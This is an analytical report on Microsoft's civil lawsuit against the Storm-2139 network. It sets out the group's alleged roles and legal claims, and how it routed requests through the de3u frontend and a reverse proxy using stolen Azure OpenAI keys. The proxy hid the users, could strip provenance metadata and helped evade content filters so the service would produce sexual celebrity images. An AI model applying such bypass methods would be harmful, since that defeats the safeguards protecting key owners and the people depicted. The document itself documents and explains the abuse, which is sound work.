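# How the Storm-2139 network was organized, according to Microsoft

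## The lawsuit and the documents behind Microsoft's account

Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a group of people in several countries. The company alleges that in 2024 they broke into its Azure OpenAI Service, which gives paying customers access to AI models. Microsoft alleges that they got in with keys stolen from its customers, wrote software that let others use those keys, and resold the access. It alleges that the group then used the service's image generator to make thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

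Microsoft made these allegations in a civil lawsuit in the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia and repeated them in blog posts and on its website, where it also calls the group FizzDogg. Most of what the public knows about the group comes from Microsoft, which is both the plaintiff and the owner of the service. So it matters which document a claim comes from and how careful Microsoft had to be when writing that document.

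### The service and its safeguards

Azure is Microsoft's cloud business, which rents out computing power and software over the internet. The Azure OpenAI Service gives Azure customers access to models made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. One of them is DALL-E, which turns written descriptions into pictures. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), customers have to meet Microsoft's eligibility criteria and accept terms that ban sexually explicit and hateful content, among other things.

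A customer's software reaches the service through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another. A request to DALL-E includes a description of the picture, the number of pictures wanted, and settings for style and quality. It also has to identify the customer, usually with an API key, a string of 52 random letters and numbers. The key works much like a password: Microsoft's computers treat whoever sends it as the customer, and Microsoft bills the customer for the request.

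Microsoft also uses classifiers, which are models trained to sort content, to check both the prompt (the text a user types) and the result for hate, sex, violence and self-harm. The classifiers grade each category on four levels from safe to high. If a prompt fails, the user gets an error instead of an image. The service also rewrites DALL-E prompts by default to lower risks such as deceptive pictures of politicians. Customers can adjust some of this, but only those Microsoft has approved get full control of the filters.

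Microsoft also runs a slower check in addition to the filters. It keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and looks for patterns of abuse. Authorized employees review flagged material, and Microsoft emails the customer once it has confirmed a problem. The email presumably works badly when a thief is using the key, since it goes to the customer whose key was stolen.

### From the discovery to the amended complaint

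Microsoft's original complaint already dated its discovery of the abuse to late July 2024, as ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reported. According to a Microsoft feature story of 8 May 2025, Phillip Misner, the head of its AI Incident Detection and Response team, learned on a Friday afternoon that July that someone was using a customer's stolen key to make sexualized images of celebrities. Misner and his coworkers revoked the key, but soon saw more stolen keys appear on an anonymous message board. The Friday was probably 26 July, the date the amended complaint gives for the start of the alleged fraud.

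Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit (DCU), a team of lawyers and investigators, brought the lawsuit. The unit sues cybercriminals and asks courts for control of their websites. Microsoft filed the case on 19 December 2024, according to Law360's docket page, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Sues Group for Creating Tools to Bypass Azure AI Security* (2025) describes a 41-page complaint against ten people whom Microsoft could not yet name. American courts let a plaintiff sue such people as "Does" and fill in the names later. Microsoft filed under seal, so the public and the defendants could not read the papers at first.

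Most of the people Microsoft sued live abroad, but it filed the case in Virginia, arguing that the group's infrastructure ran through the state. The group used a web page under ".org" and a domain under ".net", and the companies that manage all such addresses are based in Reston, Virginia. Microsoft also alleges that the group's software saved the finished images to a rented Amazon computer in Virginia.

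The court then let Microsoft seize a website. Microsoft's February 2025 blog post, *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, describes the order as a temporary restraining order and preliminary injunction. A temporary restraining order is an emergency measure that lasts days or weeks, and a judge can grant it before the other side has heard of the suit. A preliminary injunction usually lasts until the case ends. Before granting either, the judge considers whether the plaintiff is likely to win and whether it would suffer harm without the order. Neither is a finding, after a trial, that the defendants did what the plaintiff alleges.

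Microsoft obtained court orders quickly in two later suits. In a case about fraudulent certificates for signing software, it obtained a restraining order without the defendants present and asked the court in the same month to turn it into a preliminary injunction, according to internetcases' *Computer Crime* (2026). For a case about two pieces of malware, Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026) includes a complaint dated 10 June 2026, a restraining order dated 11 June and a preliminary injunction dated 7 July. A judge who rules within a day has only one side's evidence. The exact dates of the orders against Storm-2139 are less clear, but Microsoft places the seizure soon after the December filing.

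The seized site was probably aitism.net. *Microsoft sues hacking group for misusing Azure AI to create harmful content*, an advisory from the security company Rewterz, gives that name. It fits the amended complaint, in which Microsoft describes the domain as part of the group's infrastructure and asks the court to keep it out of the defendants' control.

The case became public on Friday 10 January 2025. *Microsoft Pushes To Thwart 'Scheme' To Bypass AI Security* (Grande, 2025) reported that evening that a Virginia federal judge had authorized the seizure. Microsoft announced the unsealing in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, a blog post by Steven Masada, a lawyer at the DCU. Masada wrote that the website would help Microsoft gather evidence about the people involved and "decipher how these services are monetized". So in January Microsoft was already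 alleging that the group resold access, while still working out how the money was made.

Microsoft filed the amended complaint on 27 February 2025, naming four people it accuses of supplying tools, servers or keys: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. Microsoft also said it had dropped its claims against a fifth person, Doe 2, who lives in Illinois, because of the "potential entanglements" that could arise if civil and criminal cases ran side by side. It dropped the claims without prejudice, so it can bring them again.

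The amended complaint contains seven claims. One is for unauthorized access to computers, and two are for getting around technical protections on copyrighted software. The fourth is under trademark law, because the images carried Microsoft's name in their metadata. The fifth is for racketeering, and in it Microsoft treats the group as a single criminal organization, the "Azure Abuse Enterprise". The last two, under Virginia law, are for interfering with Microsoft's computers and with its customer contracts. Microsoft wants injunctions, damages and the defendants' profits. As an alternative to its actual losses on each of the two copyright claims, it asks for $200 to $2,500 per violation for at least 2,500 violations. For 2,500 violations, that comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million per claim.

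### How reliable the documents are

A complaint is a plaintiff's own statement of what happened and what it wants the court to do about it, and its claims haven't been tested by cross-examination. But the lawyers who sign it certify to the court that its factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation, and they can face penalties if that is untrue. A blog post requires no such certification, so where the two differ, the complaint is generally the better guide to what Microsoft was prepared to defend.

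Microsoft states some claims in the amended complaint more firmly than others. It says without qualification that it found customers' keys in use for prohibited images in July 2024, but it is more cautious about matters outside its own systems. Yadegarnia "appears to reside" in Iran, and Yuen's version of the software used "what appear to be stolen Google API keys". Microsoft alleges outright that the fraud ran from 26 July 2024 until at least January 2025. To support its claim that the pattern of fraud extends before and after the conduct described in the complaint, it points to evidence it expects to get from discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand information from the other. Microsoft's account of what happened on its own servers seems the most trustworthy, since it has the logs. Its identification of particular people is harder to assess. In the May feature, Microsoft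 says that anonymous tips from members of the network, who were blaming one another, helped investigators name defendants, but it does not explain how it checked the tips.

January press coverage of the original complaint shows that Microsoft was already describing the two main programs, an image-making tool called de3u and a server program that relayed its requests (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Microsoft therefore had the core of its technical account before the unsealing set the group's members against each other, so that part cannot depend on their tips.

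The amended complaint is the fullest source, but its public copy, hosted by the law firm Akin, is visibly a draft. It is headed "[PROPOSED] AMENDED COMPLAINT" and numbered 39-1, which suggests that Microsoft attached it to a request for the court's permission to amend. The signature page has the year 2024 instead of 2025, and one sentence has the placeholder "DATE" instead of a day in January 2025. The domain is spelled both "aitism.net" and "atism.net", and the request for an injunction uses the second spelling. The list of defendants on the first page omits Doe 3, whom Microsoft accuses in the body of the document. These errors are a reason not to rely on any single date, spelling or number in the text, though they don't affect the substance of the allegations.

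Microsoft's blog posts are shorter and more confident than its court filings. In both posts, the company states that the group exploited customer credentials "scraped from public" websites or sources. In the amended complaint, filed the day it named the four defendants, Microsoft concedes that exactly how the defendants obtained all of the keys "is unknown". The posts are still worth using because they include material that the filings lack, such as a chart of the network and screenshots of messages. *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025), a 17 March note by the law firm Akin, summarizes the amended complaint and adds no evidence.

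The May 2025 feature is corporate storytelling based on interviews with Microsoft staff. It is the best source on how the company found the problem, but it is less reliable on numbers. It says the complaint alleges that ten people used the tools, but the amended complaint lists seven Does in that role. The latest document is Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the DCU's operations with a paragraph on each, which Microsoft published in May 2026 and revised in July. In it, Microsoft writes that it seized "the domains" used to sell access, while both 2025 blog posts mention only one website. Microsoft may have seized more later, or the plural may just be imprecise.

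The US National Conference of State Legislatures also hosts slides about the network. Their presenter and date are unconfirmed, so a claim found only in the slides is weaker than one Microsoft made in court.

### Where the case stands

The outcome of the lawsuit is unknown. Law360 lists it as case 1:24-cv-02323, before Judge Michael Nachmanoff, with no result. Law360's title for the case offers one hint that the court accepted the amended complaint. It now has "Does 4-10", as in the amended version, whereas in January 2025 the defendants were "Does 1-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network". But a title on a commercial website is weak evidence, and this one omits the four named defendants, who should come first if the court accepted the amendment.

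The dismissal of Doe 2 is the only known end to any part of the case. Microsoft's lawsuit is civil, and only a government can bring criminal charges. In February 2025 Microsoft wrote that it was preparing referrals to law enforcement in the United States and abroad, and that it was withholding the identities of two people, in Illinois and Florida, to avoid interfering with possible investigations. In May it wrote that its investigators were referring people for criminal charges. A referral gives the authorities information but does not require them to act on it.

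Microsoft's 2026 list mentions no arrest, charge or judgment for Storm-2139. For other groups, it reports arrests in Nigeria in December 2025 over a phishing service called RaccoonO365, and prison sentences of two to three years from an Egyptian court in February 2026 over another, Fake ONNX. Microsoft seems to like publicizing such results, so the omission is weak evidence that there had been none for Storm-2139 by July 2026. The evidence is weak because many other entries don't mention an arrest either, and prosecutors can keep charges sealed.

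If the civil case ends in a judgment, it may well be a default judgment, which a court can enter when defendants never respond. Microsoft's suits against unnamed hackers have ended this way before. In a case from 2019, the U.S. District Court (2021) in Virginia gave Microsoft a default judgment and a permanent injunction after nobody objected. The order in Justia's *Microsoft Corporation v. John Does 1-8* granted the same relief for the same reason. A court entering a default judgment generally treats the plaintiff's factual allegations as admitted, so even a win for Microsoft might leave its account of Storm-2139 as untested as it was in February 2025.

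## Who did what: creators, providers and users

In a February 2025 blog post, Microsoft sorted the people in Storm-2139 into three groups. Creators developed the tools for abusing AI services. Providers modified those tools and supplied them to others, often at several levels of service and price. Users then made forbidden images with the tools, often sexual images or images of celebrities.

Microsoft's amended complaint divides the defendants into only two groups. It calls six people the "Infrastructure Provider Defendants" and describes Does 4 to 10 as end users. These six include creators as well as providers, so "provider" has a broader meaning in the complaint than in the blog post.

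### The people in the amended complaint

The table below covers the 13 people Microsoft describes in the amended complaint, including the four it accuses by name. The groups follow the chart in the blog post. Microsoft gives no countries for Does 4 to 7 in the complaint, so theirs come from The Hacker News (2025), whose list of members seems to follow the same chart. Each country listed is where Microsoft believes the person lives.

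| Person | Alias | Country | What Microsoft alleges | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arian Yadegarnia (formerly Doe 1) | "Fiz" | Iran | Controlled the web page and source code for de3u, and had stolen Azure keys | Provider |
| Ricky Yuen | "cg-dot" | Hong Kong | Created a version of the oai reverse proxy for Google's cloud, and had what appear to be stolen Google keys | Creator |
| Alan Krysiak | "Drago" | United Kingdom | Had proxy domains, stolen credentials and a version of the oai reverse proxy for Azure and other companies' AI services | Provider |
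| Phát Phùng Tấn | "Asakuri" | Vietnam | Had and controlled the same kinds of things as "Drago" | Provider |
| Doe 2 | None given | United States (Illinois) | Had access to the oai reverse proxy tool; Microsoft dropped its claims without prejudice | Probably creator |
| Doe 3 | "Sekrit" | Austria | Had an association with aitism.net, part of the group's infrastructure | Provider |
| Doe 4 | "dazz" | United Kingdom | Made harmful images, including intimate images of celebrities without their consent | User |
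| Doe 5 | "jorge" | United States | Same as Doe 4 | User |
| Doe 6 | "jawajawaable" | Turkey | Same as Doe 4 | User |
| Doe 7 | "1phlgm" | Russia | Same as Doe 4 | User |
| Doe 8 | None given | Argentina | Gained unlawful access but did not appear to make images that broke Microsoft's terms | User |
| Doe 9 | None given | Paraguay | Same as Doe 8 | User |
| Doe 10 | None given | Denmark | Same as Doe 8 | User |

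Most of Microsoft's allegations against individual suppliers concern what they had rather than what they built. Microsoft alleges that "Fiz" controlled the place where people got de3u, the program for typing image requests, but it attributes the creation of de3u to "Defendants" as a group. The only supplier it individually credits with creating software is "cg-dot". It links Doe 3 to the website even more loosely, as "associated with" it, which could mean owning the site, running it or helping out.

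Slides hosted by the National Conference of State Legislatures, apparently Microsoft's own, contain a more direct statement about de3u. They briefly describe four unnamed "key adversaries". One created de3u and "proxy infrastructure", which fits "Fiz". Another helped adapt the oai reverse proxy to Google's cloud, which fits "cg-dot". A third operated the Yae Miko Proxy and was probably "Asakuri", since an email to Microsoft's lawyers, reproduced in the February blog post, pairs that alias with the name "Mr. Yae". The fourth managed web pages through which people reached the proxies. If the four are the named defendants, this one is "Drago", though the description would also fit Doe 3.

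### Why "Fiz" counts as a provider

Microsoft's chart lists "Fiz" as a provider, which is odd if "Fiz" made de3u. In the first sentence of its blog post, Microsoft also calls the four people it names "the primary developers" of the tools, but the chart lists three of them as providers and only "cg-dot" as a creator.

In the slides, Microsoft defines creators as people who built or contributed to the proxy software, which allowed others to run proxy services. It defines providers as people who developed "tools and websites" that let users make images. Users typed their requests into de3u, so whoever made it was a provider under this definition. Someone who improved the proxy software was a creator, even if that person never dealt with a user.

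So both groups wrote software, but they differed in whom they wrote it for. This distinction fits everyone whose place in the chart is clear. It also suggests that Doe 2, whom Microsoft connects only with the proxy software, is the American "John Doe" among the creators. No other document explains the placement of "Fiz".

### How many people there were

The complaint lists six suppliers and seven users. The blog post's chart shows more people, but its text description for readers who can't see the image gives inconsistent counts. It first describes four avatars for providers and six for users, then lists five providers and eight flags for users.

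The error is probably in the totals rather than the lists. The lists have two creators, five providers and eight users, which makes 15 people. The Hacker News also lists 15, made up of the four named defendants and 11 others. Thirteen of those 15 match the people in the complaint, and the other two are Americans who do not appear in it. The chart shows a second American supplier, so presumably one of the two is that supplier and the other is an eighth user.

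The countries don't match either. For the users, the description lists China, India, the Netherlands and Switzerland, where The Hacker News lists Turkey, Paraguay, Denmark and a second American. Whoever wrote the description probably misread some small flags. The Danish and Swiss flags both have a white cross on red, the Paraguayan and Dutch flags have red, white and blue stripes, and the Chinese and Turkish flags are red with stars. The description also puts "Asakuri" under a Chinese flag, although Microsoft names Vietnam, whose flag is a yellow star on red, in the same blog post. India's flag has no lookalike on the other list. The complaint supports The Hacker News on Paraguay and Denmark, so The Hacker News's list is the better guide to the chart.

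Microsoft withheld the identities of two people in Illinois and Florida. The one in Illinois is Doe 2. The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI tools used in celebrity deepfake scheme* described both as developers, which would make the person in Florida the second American supplier. That is plausible, but Microsoft called them only "actors" and did not explain what the person in Florida had done.

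In its May 2025 feature, Microsoft counted six toolmakers, as in the complaint, but "another 10" users, more than in the complaint or the chart. That number may come from the ten Does in the original complaint or the ten people Microsoft lists as members of the alleged racketeering enterprise. Both groups include suppliers, so neither contains ten users in addition to the six toolmakers.

The two complaints are also hard to compare because some Doe numbers refer to different people in each. The Record reported that the four named defendants and the two people in Illinois and Florida were among the original ten Does. But in the amended complaint, Microsoft gives original numbers to only two of those six, "Fiz" and Doe 2, and to Doe 3 in Austria. It describes Does 8 to 10 as "newly discovered", so those numbers now refer to people it did not know about in December 2024.

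In December, Microsoft thought that at least three of the Does were providers living outside the United States, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme*. If those were Does 1 to 3, Microsoft was wrong about Doe 2, who turned out to live in Illinois.

### What the legal claims imply about roles

Microsoft does not bring every claim against every defendant, and the claims it chose show what it was prepared to allege about each person. The table leaves out Doe 2 because Microsoft has dropped its claims against that defendant.

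| Claim | "Fiz", "Drago", "Asakuri" and Doe 3 | "cg-dot" | Does 4–7 | Does 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to computers | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Getting around protections on copyrighted software | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trafficking in tools for getting around them | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Images falsely carrying Microsoft's trademark | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Racketeering | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed as members |
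| Interference with Microsoft's computers | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Interference with customer contracts | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The case against "cg-dot" is the narrowest of those against the suppliers. Microsoft accuses "cg-dot" of trafficking in tools and belonging to the enterprise, but not of entering its computers or making images. This makes sense for someone who wrote software that other people ran. It also makes sense because the software Microsoft describes was for Google's cloud. But the trafficking claim requires a tool designed mainly to get around protections on *Microsoft's* software, and Microsoft does not explain how a version built for Google meets that requirement. Perhaps the same code also worked with Azure.

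Microsoft brings all seven claims against "Fiz", "Drago", "Asakuri" and Doe 3, but the claims do not establish that any of these providers were also users who typed prompts themselves. A person who runs a proxy sends other people's requests to Microsoft with stolen keys, and that alone could count as unauthorized access. The trademark claim is also broad enough to cover providers. Microsoft alleges that these defendants "generated and/or distributed" images, and a proxy operator arguably distributes an image by passing it back to the user who asked for it.

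The complaint is equally unclear about who sold access. Microsoft alleges that "Fiz", "Asakuri", "Drago", Doe 3 "and/or" "cg-dot" sold the group's capabilities, which would be true even if only one of them had sold anything. In the blog post, Microsoft describes providers as typically taking payment, but in court it did not specify which people took money.

Does 8 to 10 don't fit the blog post's definition of users as people who made content that broke Microsoft's rules. Microsoft alleges that these three accessed the service unlawfully to generate images, but that they did not appear to make any that broke its terms. They may have wanted ordinary pictures without paying for them. Microsoft alleges elsewhere in the complaint that the scheme was partly meant to avoid the cost of the service.

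One paragraph of the complaint makes no distinction between creators, providers and users. In it, Microsoft alleges that each defendant was the agent of every other defendant, knew of the others' actions and helped with them. Taken literally, this would mean that a person in Denmark who made no forbidden images was acting on behalf of a programmer in Hong Kong. American plaintiffs often include such a paragraph so they can try to hold each defendant liable for what the others did. Microsoft offers no separate facts to support it, and it shouldn't count as evidence about how the group worked.

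### The Azure Abuse Enterprise

Microsoft's racketeering claim is its most direct argument that these people formed an organization. It relies on the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a 1970 law aimed at organized crime. The law also lets private parties sue, and Microsoft asks for the triple damages and attorneys' fees that a winning plaintiff can collect.

A plaintiff has to show an enterprise and a pattern of crimes from a list in the law. The list includes wire fraud and access device fraud but generally not ordinary computer intrusion, which is probably why Microsoft describes the use of stolen keys as fraud. Wire fraud is a scheme to obtain money or property by deception, using electronic communications. Microsoft says the defendants deceived it about who they were each time they sent a stolen key, and used up service that its customers had paid for. Access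 device fraud covers the misuse of things like card numbers and account codes. Microsoft alleges that the defendants used and traded in unauthorized access devices, and that the proxy server and the computers running de3u were themselves counterfeit access devices.

Microsoft alleges an "association-in-fact" enterprise, which is a group of people without any legal form. In *Boyle v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court held that such a group needs a purpose, relationships among its members, and enough time to pursue the purpose, but not a hierarchy, fixed roles or a name. People who commit similar crimes independently are not an enterprise.

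Microsoft says the network had "at least" ten members: the six suppliers, including Doe 2, and Does 4 to 7. It alleges that their common purpose was to commit fraud to gain access to AI services run by Microsoft and others. According to Microsoft, the suppliers other than Doe 2 contributed money, equipment, infrastructure and logistical support, while Does 4 to 7 contributed resources, devices and "prompt engineering", which means working out how to word requests to get a desired result.

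Microsoft may have included that last allegation for a legal reason. Under *Reves v. Ernst & Young* (1993), a defendant must have had some part in directing the enterprise's affairs, and a mere customer would probably not qualify. Users who found ways around the filters for the group's benefit look a little more like participants. Microsoft makes no comparable allegation about Does 8 to 10, which may be why it left them out.

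The short duration of the alleged crimes is another weak point. The Supreme Court held in *H.J. Inc. v. Northwestern Bell* (1989) that crimes over a few weeks or months are not a pattern unless there is a threat that they will continue. Microsoft dates the access device fraud from 26 July to at least 18 August 2024, just over three weeks. It says the enterprise operated effectively from July to at least September, although it extends the wire fraud to January 2025. Microsoft therefore also alleges that the defendants would have continued if it had not replaced the stolen keys, and that they would probably start again if they obtained new ones. That prediction seems reasonable because they still had working software.

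### One organization or people sharing software

Microsoft offers little evidence of relationships among the members. It alleges that the defendants conspired at some point before July 2024, but it describes no message, meeting or payment between any two of them. Its most specific allegation is that "at least two Defendants are known associates of one another". Microsoft does not say which two, how they knew each other or whether they worked together on this scheme. Even if the allegation is true, it does not show how the other eight members were connected to the group.

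The software is better evidence, but it supports more than one interpretation. Microsoft alleges that the oai reverse proxy was designed specifically to carry requests from de3u. The two programs' dependence on each other suggests that their makers cooperated, but if the slides are right that one person created both de3u and the proxy infrastructure, no cooperation was needed. Microsoft also alleges that de3u was available to anyone who visited its page, so a stranger could have downloaded it without joining a group.

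According to the complaint, "Drago", "Asakuri" and "cg-dot" each had their own version of the proxy. Microsoft describes the operations of "Drago" and "Asakuri" in nearly identical words, and each had domains and stolen credentials. Such duplication fits two competitors who had copied the same code better than two members of one organization, who might not need it. The three could still have divided some of the labor, with "cg-dot" covering Google and the other two covering Azure and several more services.

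The blog post has somewhat better evidence that members knew of one another. After the case became public, Microsoft saw people on the group's channels guessing who the Does were. Suspected members also wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. This shows a shared community, but not that its members worked together. One informant told the lawyers that the sellers were a separate group, CyberScoop reported.

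The allegations support a supply chain in which some people built tools, others used them to run services, and others used those services. They give much weaker support for the idea that the services belonged to one operation. On the public evidence, several small operations using related software seem at least as likely as a single organization. Microsoft may have more evidence than it put in the complaint, since a plaintiff does not have to reveal it all at that stage. The legal test for an enterprise is also loose enough that a court could find one even if nobody was in charge.

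Microsoft's later work is another reason not to read too much into the word "enterprise". In its entry on the June 2026 case against the malware programs Amadey and StealC, Microsoft writes that separate criminals developed the two programs but relied on the same infrastructure and acted "in concert". It used RICO to pursue both sets of people in one case, and presents this as a better way to disrupt cybercrime than suing over each tool separately. In the same list, it describes Storm-2139 as a single "AI-abuse-as-a-service" provider, without mentioning creators, providers and users.

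## The stolen keys and the two programs

According to Microsoft, the system relied on two programs, de3u and the oai reverse proxy, and on keys stolen from Microsoft customers. Microsoft explains the programs in some detail, but it has given different accounts of where the keys came from.

### Where the keys came from

Masada's January post and Microsoft's February post both attributed the theft to scraping, the automatic collection of keys from public sources. In the May feature, Microsoft blamed the customers more directly, saying they had left the keys "exposed on a public platform".

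Microsoft is more cautious in the amended complaint, where it does not claim to know how the group got all of the keys. The original complaint was no more definite, according to The Hacker News' *AI for Harmful Content Creation* (2025). So Microsoft was already claiming more in the blog post announcing the lawsuit than it had in court.

The statements don't strictly contradict each other, since Microsoft may know how the group got some of the keys but not all of them. The complaint describes two ways to steal a key. Programmers sometimes write a key into their code and publish the code by mistake, and thieves use software to search for such keys. Thieves can also break into a private system and take the keys stored there. In a footnote, Microsoft says at least one defendant has been active on a website known for trading data from breaches. It doesn't say which defendant, or that any of the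 keys came from that site.

Scraping probably explains many of the keys. Microsoft still gave that explanation in May, after months of investigation, and it fits a theft from several unrelated companies, including some in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. But it also suits Microsoft, because it makes the leak the customers' fault. According to the complaint, keys are the default way to identify a customer on most Azure services, although Microsoft advises customers to use its Entra ID identity system for software in regular use. So a customer who leaked a key may just have kept the default.

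The group may also have stolen Entra ID tokens, which are temporary credentials that a customer's software uses to identify itself and that usually expire after about an hour. The Hacker News reported that the original complaint accused the group of using Entra ID information as well as keys, and slides apparently from Microsoft list "keys & tokens" as stolen. Tokens found in old code on a public website would probably have expired, so a thief with working tokens probably had some continuing access to a customer's systems. The amended complaint says that the case is about keys, and it mentions "token information" several times without explaining how the defendants got it.

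### The path of one request

The amended complaint has enough detail to follow a request for a single picture through the system:

1. A user opens de3u and types a description of the picture into a form. "Fiz", a provider, controlled the page where people got the program.
2. De3u turns the form into a request that looks like one from a paying customer's software, and sends it to a server running the oai reverse proxy. Creators developed the proxy software, and providers ran it.
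3. The proxy reads the request and forwards it to Microsoft's service with a stolen key. Microsoft alleges that "Fiz", "Drago" and "Asakuri", all providers, had such keys.
4. Microsoft's service accepts the key, checks the request and makes the picture, unless a filter stops it. Microsoft bills the customer who owns the key.
5. The service replies with a link to the picture and the wording it used to make it. The proxy downloads the picture and saves a copy on a rented Amazon server in Virginia. The complaint does not say which defendant rented the server.
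6. The proxy records the user's prompt and sends the result back to the user's computer.

The complaint is unclear about which program added the key in step 3. It was probably the proxy, because Microsoft alleges that the proxy altered the traffic passing through it and sent requests on to a list of Azure addresses. If so, the provider could let people use a key without showing it to them.

Website owners often put a reverse proxy in front of their own servers, so that visitors connect only to the proxy. Here, the providers put one in front of someone else's service. Microsoft would have seen a customer's key and traffic from the proxy, but not the computer of the person who typed the prompt. In the May feature, Microsoft says the proxy "hid the activity".

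The complaint is less clear on some details. It puts a tunnel, a private connection run by the internet company Cloudflare, between the proxy and Microsoft, but the Cloudflare product description it quotes better fits a connection between the users and the proxy. The complaint also describes the pictures as saved on the proxy server in one paragraph and as sent from the proxy to the Amazon server in the next, so the two servers could be the same machine.

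### Who needed technical skill

A de3u user didn't have to open an Azure account, meet Microsoft's eligibility criteria, pay, or write or buy software that can send requests, as an honest customer does. According to the complaint, the form let "less sophisticated bad actors" use stolen keys without writing any code. Microsoft also alleges that the tools were built to get around the service's content filters.

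A provider needed more skill, but not necessarily much. Someone with a copy of the proxy software had to keep a server running and supply it with working keys. The proxy's creators had already done the hardest programming for it, and, if the slides are right, "Fiz" had done the same for de3u. The supply of keys was the weak point of the system, because the software could be reused but a key was useless once Microsoft had replaced it.

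De3u may be older than the abuse Microsoft describes. The Hacker News found that the account behind its code on GitHub, a website for sharing software, dated from 8 November 2023, more than eight months before Microsoft noticed the stolen keys. The code's public description was "DALL-E 3 frontend with reverse proxy support", which means a program for typing requests that can send them through a proxy. A paying customer could also use such a program, so the date and description don't show that anyone was using de3u with stolen keys in 2023.

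### What the operator of a proxy could record

Users had to trust the person who ran the proxy. Microsoft alleges that the software logged users' prompts and the results of any content filtering, and kept copies of the pictures. A server also normally receives the internet address of whoever connects to it, although the complaint does not say that the group stored these addresses. An operator could therefore have recorded what particular people asked for. Microsoft doesn't allege that anyone used such records against users.

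The records may have been more useful to Microsoft. The proxy's logs might have shown that one request came from "dazz" and another from "jorge". Microsoft's own logs probably would not have, because they would have listed the requests under the customers whose keys the group had stolen. In CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that's bypassing AI safety measures*, a Microsoft spokesperson said the company had secured early discovery, partly to preserve evidence at places that hosted the group's infrastructure. Microsoft also redirected traffic for the seized website to its own server, where its investigators could study it.

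After the seizure, the group tried to delete web pages, the code for de3u and parts of the proxy system, according to The Hacker News, so some of the evidence may be gone. Microsoft has not said what it recovered. But in its amended complaint, Microsoft distinguishes users who made forbidden pictures from users who apparently did not, which suggests that the company had records for individual users.

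### The versions of the proxy

According to the complaint, "Drago", "Asakuri" and "cg-dot" each had an "implementation" of the oai reverse proxy, and the one "cg-dot" had was for Google's cloud. An "implementation" can be a rewritten version of a program or just a running copy, and the complaint seems to use the word for both. It says that "cg-dot" kept separate code on GitHub, so that implementation was probably a rewritten version. For "Drago" and "Asakuri" it lists web domains and stolen credentials but no separate code, so they may have run the same software with different keys. "Asakuri" probably ran the service that the slides call the Yae Miko Proxy, which sounds like the name of a service and not of a new program.

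The slides also describe the Google version slightly differently. In the complaint, Microsoft says that "cg-dot" created a "special implementation" for Google. In the slides, it says that one adversary helped develop the proxy and made it work with Google's cloud. The second description suggests shared software that several people improved, as often happens with open-source programs.

The proxy had uses beyond de3u and Microsoft. The complaint calls it software "designed specifically" to carry requests from de3u to Microsoft's systems, but also describes versions for other companies' services. The Hacker News notes that the security company Sysdig described similar thefts in May 2024, in which attackers used stolen cloud credentials to reach the AI services of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others. The proxy was probably a general tool for reaching AI services with other people's keys, and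 Microsoft's complaint covers the uses that affected Microsoft.

### The label on the pictures

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service attaches a label called Content Credentials to each picture it makes. The label is metadata, or information stored in the picture's file, and it names the service as the source. It follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that Microsoft helped found.

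In the May feature, Microsoft says that the label helped investigators establish the origin of "many" of the pictures they found. The label shows which service made a picture but not who asked for it. The complaint alleges that the group's system could replace the original metadata with de3u's own, which may be why Microsoft wrote "many" and not "all".

According to the complaint, the copies that the proxy saved still had the label. The label makes the pictures easier to trace and lets them support the trademark claim. The copies would have been good evidence that the pictures came from Microsoft's service, and the group's own software had collected them in one place.

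### How large the operation was

Microsoft has never published an exact count of the pictures, but the complaint says the defendants made "thousands of harmful images". It dates the activity from 26 July to at least 17 September 2024, or 54 days, but also says the fraud continued to January 2025, without describing any event after September. The start date probably reflects when Microsoft began to look, because Microsoft seems to have found the first stolen key that day.

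According to the slides, Microsoft also replaced 379 compromised keys and notified the customers. The number of customers may be smaller, because one customer can have several keys. It isn't clear from the slides whether the group used all 379, and Microsoft may have found some while searching for other exposed keys.

The value of the services suggests that people used the stolen keys for more than making pictures. Microsoft says in its complaint that the defendants obtained services worth more than $5,000. Its list price for a DALL-E 3 picture was roughly 4 to 12 cents, so even at the highest price $5,000 would pay for more than 40,000 pictures. Either the group made far more pictures than the word "thousands" implies, or people also used the keys for other models, such as those that write text. The second explanation seems likelier to me on these numbers alone, but $5,000 is also the minimum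 loss that the computer-access law requires, and Microsoft doesn't show how it valued the services.

The damages that Microsoft seeks on its two claims about getting around technical protections are much larger, even for the minimum number of violations that it alleges:

| | Lowest award | Highest award |
|---|---|---|
| Per violation | $200 | $2,500 |
| For 2,500 violations, under one claim | $500,000 | $6.25 million |
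| Under both claims, if a court awards both in full | $1 million | $12.5 million |

One claim is for getting around the protections, and the other is for supplying tools or services to do so. Microsoft does not explain how it arrived at 2,500 acts for either. A single request through the proxy might count under both, since the user gets around the protection and the provider supplies the means.

It is also uncertain whether using a stolen key counts as getting around a protection. In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), a federal court in New York held that using someone else's valid password did not. A federal court in California took the opposite view in *Actuate v. IBM* (2010). This may be why Microsoft stresses in the complaint that the software also manipulated requests and evaded the filters, which goes beyond presenting a valid key.

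### What Microsoft repaired

Besides replacing the keys, Microsoft says in the slides that it took these steps:

- It added protections and alerts to Microsoft Defender, its security software.
- It strengthened the guardrails on its AI services and created more internal checks for fraud and abuse.
- It improved its monitoring of public online discussion.
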